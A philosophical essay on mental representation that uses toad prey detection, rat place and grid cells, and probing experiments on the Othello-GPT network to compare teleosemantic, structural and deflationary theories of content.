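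Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show why someone might prefer an account like this. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a place without snorf. But these kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and may never have learned what a snorf looks like. Neander can say that the state represents red.

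Millikan accepts the odd result. She thinks we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it, since otherwise no animal's perception could represent food as nutritious. Her point is convincing for thoughts, which can be about tomorrow even though tomorrow has never caused anything, but less so for early vision, where scientists want to know how the brain gets from a pattern of light to a shape. Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, so it needs a supplement to explain thoughts about food or danger.

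### What keeps a behaviour going

The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a more general theory in a 2018 book, and Egan (2020) quotes its main definitions in *Content is Pragmatic*. An outcome is *robust* if a system produces it across a range of inputs and external conditions. It is *stabilised* if the system produces it now because of the effects of producing it in the past. This can happen because the outcome helped ancestors to reproduce, because the system learned from feedback, or because the outcome helped the individual organism to stay alive. A robust outcome is a *task function* if one of these processes has stabilised it or if someone designed the system to produce it.

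In toads, catching food seems to meet both conditions. Toads catch worms, beetles and woodlice, in different places and against different backgrounds, and those that get food survive to do it again. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes would fail the robustness condition. If it also closed them when the light changed, it would barely meet the condition.

Internal states help explain how a system performs its functions because they stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlating with prey. According to Shea, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task functions. In his example, a frog catches flies using an internal state that correlates with both little black things and nutritious flying objects. The first correlation explains the frog's success only if we add that little black things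 are usually nutritious. The second needs no such addition, so the state represents a nutritious flying object, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents the pellet. By the same reasoning, the toad's snap at a cardboard strip would be an error.

Shea warns against taking this example too seriously. In real animals, an early visual signal usually serves several purposes, which he says would favour contents such as "little black thing". The usual conclusion about flies is based on a simplified frog whose signal leads straight to a snap.

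### Does the theorist choose the content?

Egan denies that the facts determine which of these contents is correct. In the comments on the summary of her book, she matches three descriptions of the frog's state to what a scientist might want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an account of how the state helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" an account of how the prey-catching mechanism works. She concludes that the choice between them depends partly on the scientist's interests.

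The toad is a stronger case for Egan than the filter that vision and hearing might share, because the three rival contents are all proposed for a single state of one animal.

She criticizes Shea for reaching a definite answer only by preferring simpler explanations. The correlation with little black things is as real as the correlation with nutritious ones, and the frog relies on both. Once we describe the frog's task as getting nutrients, it is neater to mention nutrients again when we describe its internal state. But a preference for neat explanations is a fact about theorists, so a theory on which content is found in nature can't rely on it. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan makes a similar complaint about theories based on information or function in general. She thinks none of them yields content as definite as we take mental content to be.

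Shea replies to her in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* that causes fix the content, and that the explanations are clearer only because they mention the right causes. A fly's being black doesn't cause the frog to survive. Similarly, if an object on a set of scales is both large and heavy, its mass tips the scales, not its volume, regardless of which is easier to explain. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the frog survives because the object was a fly or because it was nutritious, but he rules out its being black as the cause.

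It isn't obvious that the explanation can leave out the worm's appearance. The toad wouldn't have snapped at the worm if it hadn't been worm-shaped, so the shape helped to cause the meal. Shea must be asking a narrower question about why snapping at that place did the toad any good. It did so because there was food there, and this doesn't depend on our interests. But Neander asks what made the cells fire, and her answer, that the thing was worm-shaped and moving, is just as objective. Egan can accept all these causal facts and still ask why one set of causes rather than the other should determine what the cells represent.

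Shea's best answer is that content should explain success and failure. On his account, if nothing else goes wrong, a toad gets food when the activity is accurate and fails when it isn't. On Neander's account, a toad can represent the strip accurately and still get cardboard instead of food. Neander could reply that content should explain how the visual system works. Both reasons are good, but they concern what we want from talk of content, so this part of the dispute supports Egan.

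Egan also argues that Shea's explanation doesn't need content. A biologist can say that worms make the cells fire, that the firing makes the toad snap and that snapping at worms usually gets it food. Shea replies that correlations like these don't explain why a meal counts as a success and a mouthful of cardboard doesn't. We need the history that stabilised the behaviour to explain that. But the history is causal too, so Egan can include it in her explanation without saying that anything represents anything. In his book, Shea says that someone who accepts all this is only refusing to use the word "representation".

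Egan thinks the disagreement is about more than a word, because a mistake is more than a failure. The toad's history explains why snapping at cardboard is a failure, but a heart that stops pumping has also failed, and it isn't mistaken about anything. To say that the toad's cells were mistaken about the cardboard, we have to add that their activity was supposed to match how things were. Shea thinks the causal facts already establish this, because the activity helps the toad only when it corresponds to food. Egan thinks this correspondence and its effects are all there is, and that calling the activity "false" is part of the gloss.

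### One content, several or none

Orlandi agrees with Ramsey that Egan's argument from indeterminacy fails. If we can't say exactly what the toad's cells represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that our interests decide what they represent. Orlandi adds that some descriptions are plainly worse than others, given how the mechanism works, the system it belongs to and the toad's environment.

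This is a good answer to anyone who argues from our ignorance, but Egan's argument would stand even if we knew every detail of the toad's brain and evolution. We could still have both "food" and "worm-shaped moving thing" as candidates for what the toad represents. To answer her, a realist has to find a fact that rules one of them out or accept that both are correct.

Collier takes the second option, holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of *covarying* with (tending to occur together with). T5.2 activity has the function of covarying with worm-like features and also with prey, so it has both contents. The content about worm-like features explains how the visual circuit works, and the content about prey explains why it is appropriate for the toad to snap. When the toad snaps at a cardboard strip, the activity represents the shape correctly but misrepresents the strip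 as prey.

Collier's view sounds like Egan's because both connect each content with an explanatory aim, but they differ about what would be true if nobody were explaining anything. If a toad snapped at a drifting twig before there were any biologists, Collier would say that its cells misrepresented the twig as prey, while Egan would say the snap was a mistake only under our gloss.

T5.2 activity might instead have no content at all, as the radical enactivists Hutto and Myin would say. They don't have to choose between food and worm-shaped things as its content. But they also can't say that the toad's visual system is ever wrong, even when damage makes a toad hunt everything that moves. They would have to describe that behavior as only a malfunction.

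We can't choose between Collier's view and Egan's just by noting that theorists have several explanatory aims. An atlas may have one map of rainfall and another of roads, and a traveller's interests determine which map she opens but not what is on it. The toad's state could likewise have two contents, each corresponding to a different fact about why toads have these cells. Theorists would then choose which content to mention, but only from the small range that the facts allow. This seems to fit the toad better than the claim that content depends on our interests, provided that function can give a state content at all, and the indeterminacy argument gives us no reason to think that it can't.

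### The need for a history

All these function-based theories have the surprising consequence that an exact physical copy of an animal could lack the animal's representations. Philosophers usually discuss this with an example from Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. Suppose it produced a copy of a toad instead. The copy would turn towards worms and ignore antiworms, and its T5.2 cells would fire just as an ordinary toad's do. But it has no ancestors, so natural selection has given its cells no function, and on Millikan's theory and Neander's their activity represents nothing.

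Many people find this hard to believe, because the two toads would be indistinguishable. Teleosemantic theorists usually reply that they are describing what representation really is, and that everyday judgments about it may be as unreliable as untrained judgments about the nature of water. This is a fair reply, but it succeeds only if the theory has enough support from elsewhere to outweigh our judgment about the example.

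Shea's theory softens the consequence because, as Egan notes, a swamp creature could soon acquire functions by learning and by surviving. Once the swamp toad has lived for a while on the worms it catches, its snapping has helped keep it alive, and its cells can begin to represent food.

Learning can also change what an ordinary toad does. Toads that people regularly feed by hand become less selective, and Ewert thinks they become more ready to hunt things other toads would ignore or avoid. If a toad turns towards a hand because hands have brought it food, then on Shea's theory feedback has given that response a function that evolution did not.

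Some theorists count only recent selection when they assign functions, because the ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but flying isn't a function of a penguin's flippers. Shea holds that a designer's intention can replace a history of selection, but the function then depends on the designer's mind.

On these theories, a system's states have content of their own only if the results of earlier behaviour, through selection, learning or survival, help to explain why the system now behaves as it does. Useful behaviour alone does not give them that content.

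## A rat's map of its surroundings, and representation by structure

As a rat wanders around a box, some cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, fire only when the rat is in a certain spot. One cell may fire in the north corner and another beside the food bowl. Neuroscientists discovered these *place cells* in the early 1970s. The discovery seemed to confirm the psychologist Edward Tolman's earlier argument that rats get through mazes using a "cognitive map". *New Approaches to 3D Vision* explains that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel then claimed that the hippocampus is this map, that its geometry is Euclidean and that it is centred on the world rather than the animal.

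A single place cell is rather like one of the toad's T5.2 cells, because it responds to one sort of situation. If place cells form a map, they do so because of how they relate to each other.

### How the cells mirror the box

The area where a place cell fires is its *place field*. Suppose three cells have fields along a straight track, the first from 0 to 40 centimetres, the second from 20 to 60 and the third from 80 to 120. When a rat runs down the track, the first two cells fire together between 20 and 40 centimetres, but the first and third never do. In general, the closer two fields are, the more often their cells fire at the same time.

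Place cells that often fire together tend to strengthen their connections, so the connections come to follow the layout of the track too. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls place cells perhaps the most famous example of a structural correspondence in the brain.

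The mapping takes each cell to its place field, and co-activation among cells corresponds to nearness among places. The cells' locations in the hippocampus play no part in this. Two cells that touch may have fields at opposite ends of the box, so nobody could find a picture of the box by looking at the tissue.

### Planning a route before taking it

Williams mentions several models in which a rat uses these connections "offline", to find a short route to a goal before it moves. In one, which Alliston Reid and John Staddon published in 1998, activity spreads from the goal through the rest of the map, and the rat then moves towards whichever neighbouring place has the most activity. The activity in their model diffuses gradually, but a simpler rule is enough to show the idea.

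Suppose a rat can get from its nest, N, to some food, F, by two routes. The short one goes through A and B, and the long one goes through C, D and E. One cell stands for each place, and only cells for adjoining places are connected. The cell for F has an activity of 1, and every other cell takes on half the activity of its most active neighbour. B and E therefore get 1/2, A and D get 1/4, and C and N get 1/8. At the nest, the rat compares A (1/4) with C (1/8). A is higher, so it goes to A, then B, then the food.

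Suppose the rat finds a new wall between A and B, and the connection between those two cells disappears. When the activity spreads again, C still has 1/8, but N has only 1/16 and A only 1/32. From A, the rat goes back to the nest and takes the long route through C, D and E, though it may never have made this whole journey before. A rat that had only memorised the turns of the short route would be stuck at the wall.

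Real place cells do become active when the rat is somewhere else. While a rat rests or plans, these hippocampal cells briefly signal sequences of distant places, which neuroscientists call *replay*. *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* reports the suggestion that the brain produces some of these sequences by using a model of the world to predict possible futures.

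Rats can activate the cells for distant places at will. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) connected rats' brains to a virtual arena. The rats reached goals there, or moved objects to them, just by producing and sustaining the hippocampal activity that went with the goals' locations. But the experimenters' equipment turned that activity into movement, so the experiment doesn't show how the rest of a rat's brain uses it.

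### Two tests for a correspondence

Nearly any two collections match under some mapping, so a match alone can't make place cells a representation of the box. Defenders of structural theories of mental representation, including William Ramsey, Nicholas Shea, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, say the system must also *exploit* the match.

Ramsey's reason is that anyone who calls an inner state a representation should be able to say how it works as a representation inside the system. He calls this the *job description challenge*. He thinks maps and models meet it because a system can use them for surrogate reasoning, as the economist did with the water in her machine.

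Shea asks whether the system's processing is sensitive to the relation among the inner states. In the route-planning model it is, because activity passes from one cell to another only along connections. The distances between cells in the tissue might happen to match the distances between some shops in London, but the planning process would not depend on how far apart the cells are. So the rat doesn't exploit that correspondence, however exact it is.

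The other test is whether success depends on how good the match is. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski put this in terms of intervention. If we made the map match the surroundings less well and changed nothing else, the animal should do worse. Suppose we add a connection in the model between the cells for N and E, although a wall separates those places. E has an activity of 1/2, so the rat will try to go straight from the nest to E and run into the wall. The false connection explains why this journey fails, and why the rat can still get from D to the food.

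Shea adds that the task must be one of the system's functions, which learning or another stabilising process can establish. For a rat, finding food clearly meets this condition.

The tests rule out most accidental matches without mentioning anyone who interprets the cells. They also deal with one of Suárez's objections to similarity, that it has no direction. The rat's brain uses the relations among its cells to deal with the box, but the box doesn't use the brain in this way.

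So far these tests apply only to a model, and real rats may not plan this way. Neuroscientists have to interfere with the cells to find out whether animals exploit the correspondence.

### Switching on place cells in mice

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone, the trial ended in failure.

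The experimenters had modified the mice's hippocampal cells so that light would activate them. In an average session, they recorded about 600 cells, 141 of which had place fields on the track. They then chose a group of cells and used a laser to activate them over the course of a second whenever the mouse reached the middle of the track. In some sessions they chose cells with fields in the reward zone, and in others they chose cells with fields near the start or cells that weren't place cells.

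Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, as if they had already reached the reward zone. This result came from 12 sessions with 8 mice, and on average only about 15 of the chosen cells responded to the laser. The increase in licking tended to be larger when more cells responded. Activating start-zone cells didn't make the mice lick more, but made them more likely to run past the reward zone. Activating cells that weren't place cells had neither effect, even though more cells responded in those sessions.

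This is good evidence that place cells help to guide behaviour, but it doesn't test whether mice exploit the *relations* among the cells. Robinson and colleagues activated a group of cells that all had fields in the same zone, and a direct link from those cells to licking would explain what happened. Separate detectors, each with its own effect on behaviour, might have given the same result.

One finding hints at something more map-like. After the experimenters activated place cells, some other place cells became less active than usual, which didn't happen after they activated cells that weren't place cells. Robinson and colleagues suggest that place cells may interact more with cells in the same map than with cells outside it. To test the structural theory directly, experimenters would change which place cells excite which others, leave each cell's own place field alone, and see whether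 the animal then chose the wrong routes.

### Do animals get lost when the structure is disturbed?

Astobiza (2025) says in *Neural representations* that recent experiments have already shown something close to this. Two of his three main examples are about *grid cells* in the entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells whose patterns have the same spacing belong to one *module*.

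According to Astobiza, accurate navigation collapses when something briefly disrupts the relations among grid-cell modules. He cites Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, but they didn't disrupt the grid cells or report such a collapse. They recorded from rats that were running around or asleep. The position they decoded from the cells often swept outwards from the rat's actual position within a cycle of activity lasting about an eighth of a second, usually a little to the left in one cycle and to the right in the next. The sweeps averaged about 22 centimetres. Some went beyond the edges of a raised track, to places the rat had never visited and couldn't reach.

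The sweeps are relevant to the structural theory, but decoded sweeps can easily mislead us. Earlier studies of rats in T-shaped mazes had found hippocampal activity that seemed to run down the left arm and then the right, as if the rat were considering its options. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* describes a simulation in which entorhinal sweeps alternated between left and right regardless of the maze's shape. The hippocampal sweeps decoded from this simulation still appeared to follow the two arms. So even when decoded activity matches a maze, the rat may not be using that activity to choose an arm.

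Astobiza also says that a fixed link between landmarks and grid cells establishes a "veridical mapping" of a new environment after a single exposure, and cites Wen, Sorscher and colleagues' *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* (2024). They found that mice's grid cells settle into a stable pattern after about one trial. But they also found that landmarks distort the pattern, so equal distances on the track don't correspond to equal distances in the cells' activity.

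One of their experiments comes much closer to testing whether success depends on the match. Mice learned to find a hidden reward zone on a virtual track with four landmarks, and the experimenters trained a decoder to work out a mouse's position from its grid cells. They then moved the first three landmarks by 35 centimetres, and later moved the fourth by the same amount. After the move, the decoder's estimates became distorted and didn't recover, but the mice were as accurate as before in fewer than ten trials.

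If success depended only on how well the grid cells matched the track, the mice should have gone on making mistakes. They still seem to have used the grid cells, though. When Wen and colleagues silenced the entorhinal cortex with a drug, the mice became worse at licking in the right place. Their licking was also slightly more accurate on trials when the grid cells' activity was more stable. A later stage, perhaps in the hippocampus, probably learned quickly to use the distorted pattern. Wen and colleagues showed that a decoder with a fast learning rule could do this.

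A defender of the structural theory can say that the map's consistency is what matters, or that the relevant match is between the track and the whole system, including the part that reads the map. Both replies are reasonable, but she has to say which relations matter before she sees how the animal behaves. Otherwise she could always find some match that was good when the animal succeeded and bad when it failed.

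In his third example, Astobiza says that replay lets rodents act optimally when they return to an environment, without further learning. But in Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, the agents that act optimally are simulated. One kind of agent used only its absolute position, and the other used its distance and direction from walls and rewards. Both did well where they had trained, but only the second kind found good routes when the walls and rewards were in new places. An agent that has learned how to respond to a reward three steps to the north can do so anywhere.

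Bakermans and colleagues also analysed recordings from real rodents. After the animals discovered a landmark and replay occurred, new place fields appeared some distance from it. When the landmark moved, a new field appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position. These findings fit the idea that replay helps build the map, but they don't show what animals would do if the map were wrong.

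More recently, Chadney, Guardamagna and colleagues (2026) did interfere with the input to place cells. In *The emergence of a novel CA1 spatial map requires direct entorhinal input*, they silenced the direct signals from the entorhinal cortex to one part of the hippocampus. Place cells there fired normally in a familiar environment, but the silencing impaired the rearrangement of place fields that usually happens in a new one. The entorhinal signals therefore seem to matter more for making a new map than for keeping an old one. This result again concerns the map rather than the animal's ability to find its way.

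Behaviour can also support the theory without any interference. Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024), in *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, trained monkeys to move with a joystick from one landmark to another along a line, without seeing the landmarks in between. The monkeys could also do this for new pairs of landmarks. Memorised answers wouldn't have covered the new pairs, so the monkeys must have learned something about how the landmarks were arranged.

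There is fairly good evidence that mammals use map-like structure and that place cells guide their behavior. There is much less direct evidence that the animals' success depends on the particular correspondence between which place cells fire together and which places are close together, and Astobiza's summaries understate this gap.

### Does a brain need structure because it has no user?

Astobiza's main argument is philosophical, and it could succeed even if those summaries are wrong. He distinguishes *imposed* from *intrinsic* representations. People make imposed representations, such as the Phillips-Newlyn machine, to reason and communicate. Intrinsic representations, such as the rat's place cells, arise within a system and guide what the rest of it does.

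Astobiza accepts that Suárez's account works well for imposed representations. Economists intend the machine to stand for an economy, and they have the skill to draw inferences from it. But place cells have no competent and informed users. They send signals to other cells, which have no intentions and no knowledge of the box. He concludes that structural correspondence is optional in a scientist's model but often necessary in a brain.

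He doesn't think correspondence is enough. Following Gualtiero Piccinini, he says the cells must also have a causal link to what they represent, at least while the animal is learning. The animal must be able to use them when the thing they represent is absent, and other parts of the brain must use them to guide behaviour.

Some of his supporting arguments don't seem to count against Suárez's theory. He imagines an animal that represents an approaching predator in the way Suárez describes, fails to recognise it and gets eaten. But the theory is about what it is for a model to represent something. It isn't a way of perceiving that an animal could use instead of accurate vision, just as a deflationary theory of truth isn't a reason to believe falsehoods.

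Astobiza also argues from medicine that a doctor can't treat a damaged brain with a model that only predicts well, because she needs to know which circuits are at fault. That is true, but it concerns how a scientist's model should match the brain, not how the brain's states represent the world. Suárez can agree that doctors need accurate models of mechanisms.

Astobiza also overstates how accurate brains have to be. He says that significant misrepresentation can be a useful simplification in science but is a catastrophic failure in an animal. Toads tolerate many mistakes about prey, and Wen and colleagues' mice managed well with a distorted map.

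One could reply that Suárez never offered a theory of the brain. Astobiza quotes him as saying that a theory of scientific representation needn't explain how humans evolved the ability to form mental images. Astobiza answers that Suárez elsewhere presents his two conditions as the most general ones for "cognitive representation", and that scientists' models depend on what goes on in scientists' brains. If Suárez meant his conditions to cover brain states, the criticism is fair. But the dependence of models on brains doesn't count against his account of models. An economist can likewise explain what money is in terms of people's intentions without explaining how people come to have them.

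A better reply is that a fact can explain success without giving a state its content. Suárez treats the similarity between the machine and the economy this way, and someone could say the same about the rat. The match between place cells and the box would explain why the rat finds its food, but something else would make the cells represent the box.

People decided what the machine's pipes stand for, and Astobiza can fairly ask what determines this for a rat's map. Structure is one candidate, but there is another. A place cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, and it came to do so because the rat explored that place. This causal link, together with the cell's function, could determine which place the cell stands for.

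Structure alone can't determine what a rat's place cells represent. Suppose a laboratory has two identical boxes, and a rat has only ever been in one of them. The relations among its place cells match both boxes equally well. If the cells represent only the box the rat knows, that must be because of the rat's history with it. Astobiza seems to concede this by requiring a causal link.

Structure may still give the cells some of their content. If one cell is linked with A and another with B, the connection between the two cells might carry the information that A is next to B, which the separate links don't. The sweeps that Vollan and colleagues recorded are another possible example. Some sweeps extended to spots in mid-air beside the track, and no grid cell learned to respond to such a spot by firing while the rat was there. The scientists could decode these spots only because grid cells keep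 their relations to each other, so the pattern continues past the edge of the track. If a sweep is about such a spot, structure is a large part of the reason. Vollan and colleagues suggest that sweeps help animals build maps of nearby space, but their recordings don't show that rats use the sweeps that leave the track.

So Astobiza is right that an account that relies on users can't explain the rat's map, but structure isn't the only alternative. The most plausible view combines structure with causal history and function.

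### Could a thermostat have a map?

In *Structural Representations Do Not Meet the Job Description Challenge* (2021), Marco Facchin argues that structural representations don't qualify as representations. He starts from Ramsey's view that simple detectors aren't representations, because they only act as links in a causal chain. He then turns to Gładziejewski's account of structural representation, which he considers the most demanding. On that account, an inner state must be structurally similar to its target, guide action, be able to work when the target is absent, and let the system detect its own errors. Facchin argues that some detectors meet all of these conditions. If detectors aren't representations, then meeting the conditions isn't enough to make something a representation.

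The metal strip in an old thermostat shows why this worry is serious. The strip bends further as the room gets colder, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. It also controls the heating. We could add a part that holds the strip in its last position for a while, and another that detects when the heating has failed to warm the room. The device would then seem to meet all four conditions, but it is hard to believe it has anything like a map.

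Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already argued that detectors are different, and the tests of exploitation suggest why. If the thermostat only switches the heating on below 18 degrees, it works because one range of positions goes with one range of temperatures. The relation between the positions for 10 and 12 degrees doesn't affect how it works. In the route-planning model, the relation between the cells for A and B matters even when the rat is at neither place. The thermostat therefore fails the first test, despite the similarity between its positions and the temperatures.

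This doesn't fully remove the problem. A fancier thermostat might turn the heating up in proportion to the cold. If we scrambled the order of its strip's positions, the thermostat would heat the room badly, so it does seem to rely on that order. A defender of structural representation could accept that such a device has a very simple representation of temperature. Or she could require the system to combine relations to reach results that no single state would give it, as the rat does when it works out a detour. Neither reply draws a sharp boundary between thermostats and rats, but a distinction can hold without one, as the distinction between hills and mountains does.

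She could also question Facchin's starting point. Millikan and Neander think that the toad's T5.2 cells, which are detectors, represent something. If some detectors are representations, we can't deny that structural representations represent just because they have a lot in common with detectors.

### Is the map only a gloss?

Egan could accept everything in the route-planning model. The connections between cells match the passages between places, the rat's brain uses the connections, and the rat finds food because the two match. She would say that this explanation is already complete and that calling the cells a map of the box is a gloss.

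Her main argument for this, that the facts leave content indeterminate, is weaker here than it was for the toad. In an open box, co-activation goes with both the straight-line distance between two places and the time it takes to walk between them. A wall between two nearby places makes the walk longer without changing the distance. A map for planning routes has to reflect the paths the rat can walk, so the rat's success depends on the correspondence with walking time, and a theorist doesn't have to choose which relation the cells represent. Williams points out that a match with one structure may exist only because that structure resembles another, which explains behaviour more directly. Experimenters can find out which structure matters by varying the two independently.

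This account settles what the relations between cells represent better than it settles what each cell represents. The cell for A might represent the place A or the view from A. The views are arranged in the same way as the places, and a map of either would lead the rat to its food. Someone explaining why the rat gets fed will naturally mention places, while someone studying how signals from the eyes reach the hippocampus may prefer to mention views. This dispute is much the same as the one about food and worm-shaped things.

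Egan's claim that a failure isn't yet a mistake is also harder to maintain for a map. When the rat runs into the wall between N and E, it can drop the false connection and keep the rest. The fault is in one part of the map, which corresponds to one part of the box, and removing it restores the match. This is more like correcting a belief than like the failure of a heart. Egan can still describe all this in terms of connections, walls and collisions. But her description has to compare the connections with the passages, and we can use this comparison to predict which journeys will succeed. That is most of what we mean when we call a map accurate or inaccurate. She can still deny that the connections are *supposed* to match the passages. The map's structure doesn't establish that they are, so a realist has to appeal to what the rat's brain learned or evolved to do.

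## A board position inside a network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it no rules and no pictures of a board, yet some of its internal states seem to track where the discs are. Nobody assigned these states a meaning. Experimenters can measure and change all of them, which they can't do with the cells in a rat's brain.

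### Learning to move without seeing the board

The game starts with black discs on two of the centre squares, D4 and E5, and white discs on the other two, D5 and E4. A player must place a disc so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Black can open with C5, for instance, because the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and the black disc on E5. The disc on D5 turns black, and White can reply with C4, C6 or E6.

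Whether a move is legal depends on how the discs are arranged across the whole board, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. Discs may change colour many times, so a player can't tell which moves are legal from the last move alone.

Othello-GPT is a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network processes a list of moves. For each move, its eight layers each produce a set of 512 numbers, called *activations*, and the network then gives every square a probability of being the next move. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships.

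The network trained on random games gave its highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Before training, it did so 93.29% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. They tested it on games with all four openings, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

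### What a probe can show

Li and colleagues looked for the board position using probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They had the correct answers for this training because a simple program can compute the board from the moves.

The same fact makes a probe's success hard to interpret. If the activations only stored the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the board from them. The network might also contain information it never uses. Li and colleagues therefore compared trained and untrained networks, using two types of probe. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a *non-linear* probe can combine activations in more complicated ways.

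| Network | Top prediction illegal | Squares wrong, best linear probe | Squares wrong, best non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about half the time. Even on the untrained network, which preserves some information about the moves, the non-linear probe was wrong on only a quarter of the squares. That is still a lot of errors, so the probe could not compute the board on its own, and training must have made the board much easier to recover.

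Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially non-linear. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe trained to classify discs as black or white reached about 75%.

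A simplified example shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose some weighted sum of the activations, v, is +1 when the disc on D4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". If a black disc stays on D4, v is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when v × t = 1. A linear probe can add v and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. The network's code is convenient because the rule for trapping discs, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players.

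### Changing a disc

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations without changing the list of moves. Suppose Black has opened with C5, and an experimenter alters the activations so that the probe's output for D4 changes from black to white. If D4 were white, White could no longer play C4 but could now play B6, D6 and F6, as well as C6 and E6, which were already legal. So if the network relies on these activations as a record of the board, its predictions should shift to those five squares. The network can't have learned to do this from an example, because no legal game leads to the altered board.

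Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an altered board with five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Before they changed the network's activations, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. Afterward, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06.

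The procedure for making these changes was fairly complicated, but Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. Adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" changed who owned a disc, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding one for "empty" removed a disc, and the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

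Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty:

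I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, such as who owns the disc on D4, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations h. If "mine" and "yours" are equally likely, H(Z) is one bit. If the activations always determine which it is, H(Z | h) is zero, so they carry one bit of information about Z. A successful probe puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and Othello-GPT easily meets this criterion. But the untrained network also carries some information about the board, so the criterion doesn't exclude much.

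To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding would reduce that information, leave everything else as it was, and check that the output gets worse in an expected way. Suppose a language model is predicting the verb after "the man with the children". If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should become less reliable at choosing "is" over "are". A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't be good evidence, because that is a change of tense.

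The Othello experiments are more demanding because they replace the information about a disc rather than just reducing it, and the predictions have to change to a particular new set of moves. The low error rates also suggest that the network's information about the rest of the board stayed much the same, since many of the predicted moves would have been wrong if the changes had disturbed other discs.

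The experiments also show that misrepresentation is possible. In the example with D4, the network would give a high probability to D6, which is illegal in the actual game, because its activations match a board on which D4 is white. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar error in a small circuit that compares facial expressions. Part of the circuit misrepresents two inputs as the same, which helps explain why the circuit gives the wrong answer.

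In the Othello experiments, though, the experimenters caused the errors. Harding's test starts with a failure, corrects the activations and checks whether the output improves. The network trained on championship games would be a good subject, since about one in twenty of its top predictions is illegal. If a probe found a disc wrongly encoded just before an illegal prediction, and correcting that disc made the prediction legal, we could say that the network had misrepresented the board without anyone's interference.

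### Could it be a lookup table?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses Othello-GPT to argue that language models behave as they do partly because they process representations. He wants a stricter notion of representation than the usual one in machine learning, where almost any activation between input and output counts. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, exploiting this information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. He says these conditions are sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

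Yetman leaves out Harding's requirement about misrepresentation. He points out that a map of Toronto with only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who misuses an accurate map will get lost. So how accurate a map is doesn't by itself explain whether the driver succeeds or fails. This seems right, but it isn't a reason to drop Harding's criterion, which requires only that a state *could* be wrong and which the map with bad side streets meets.

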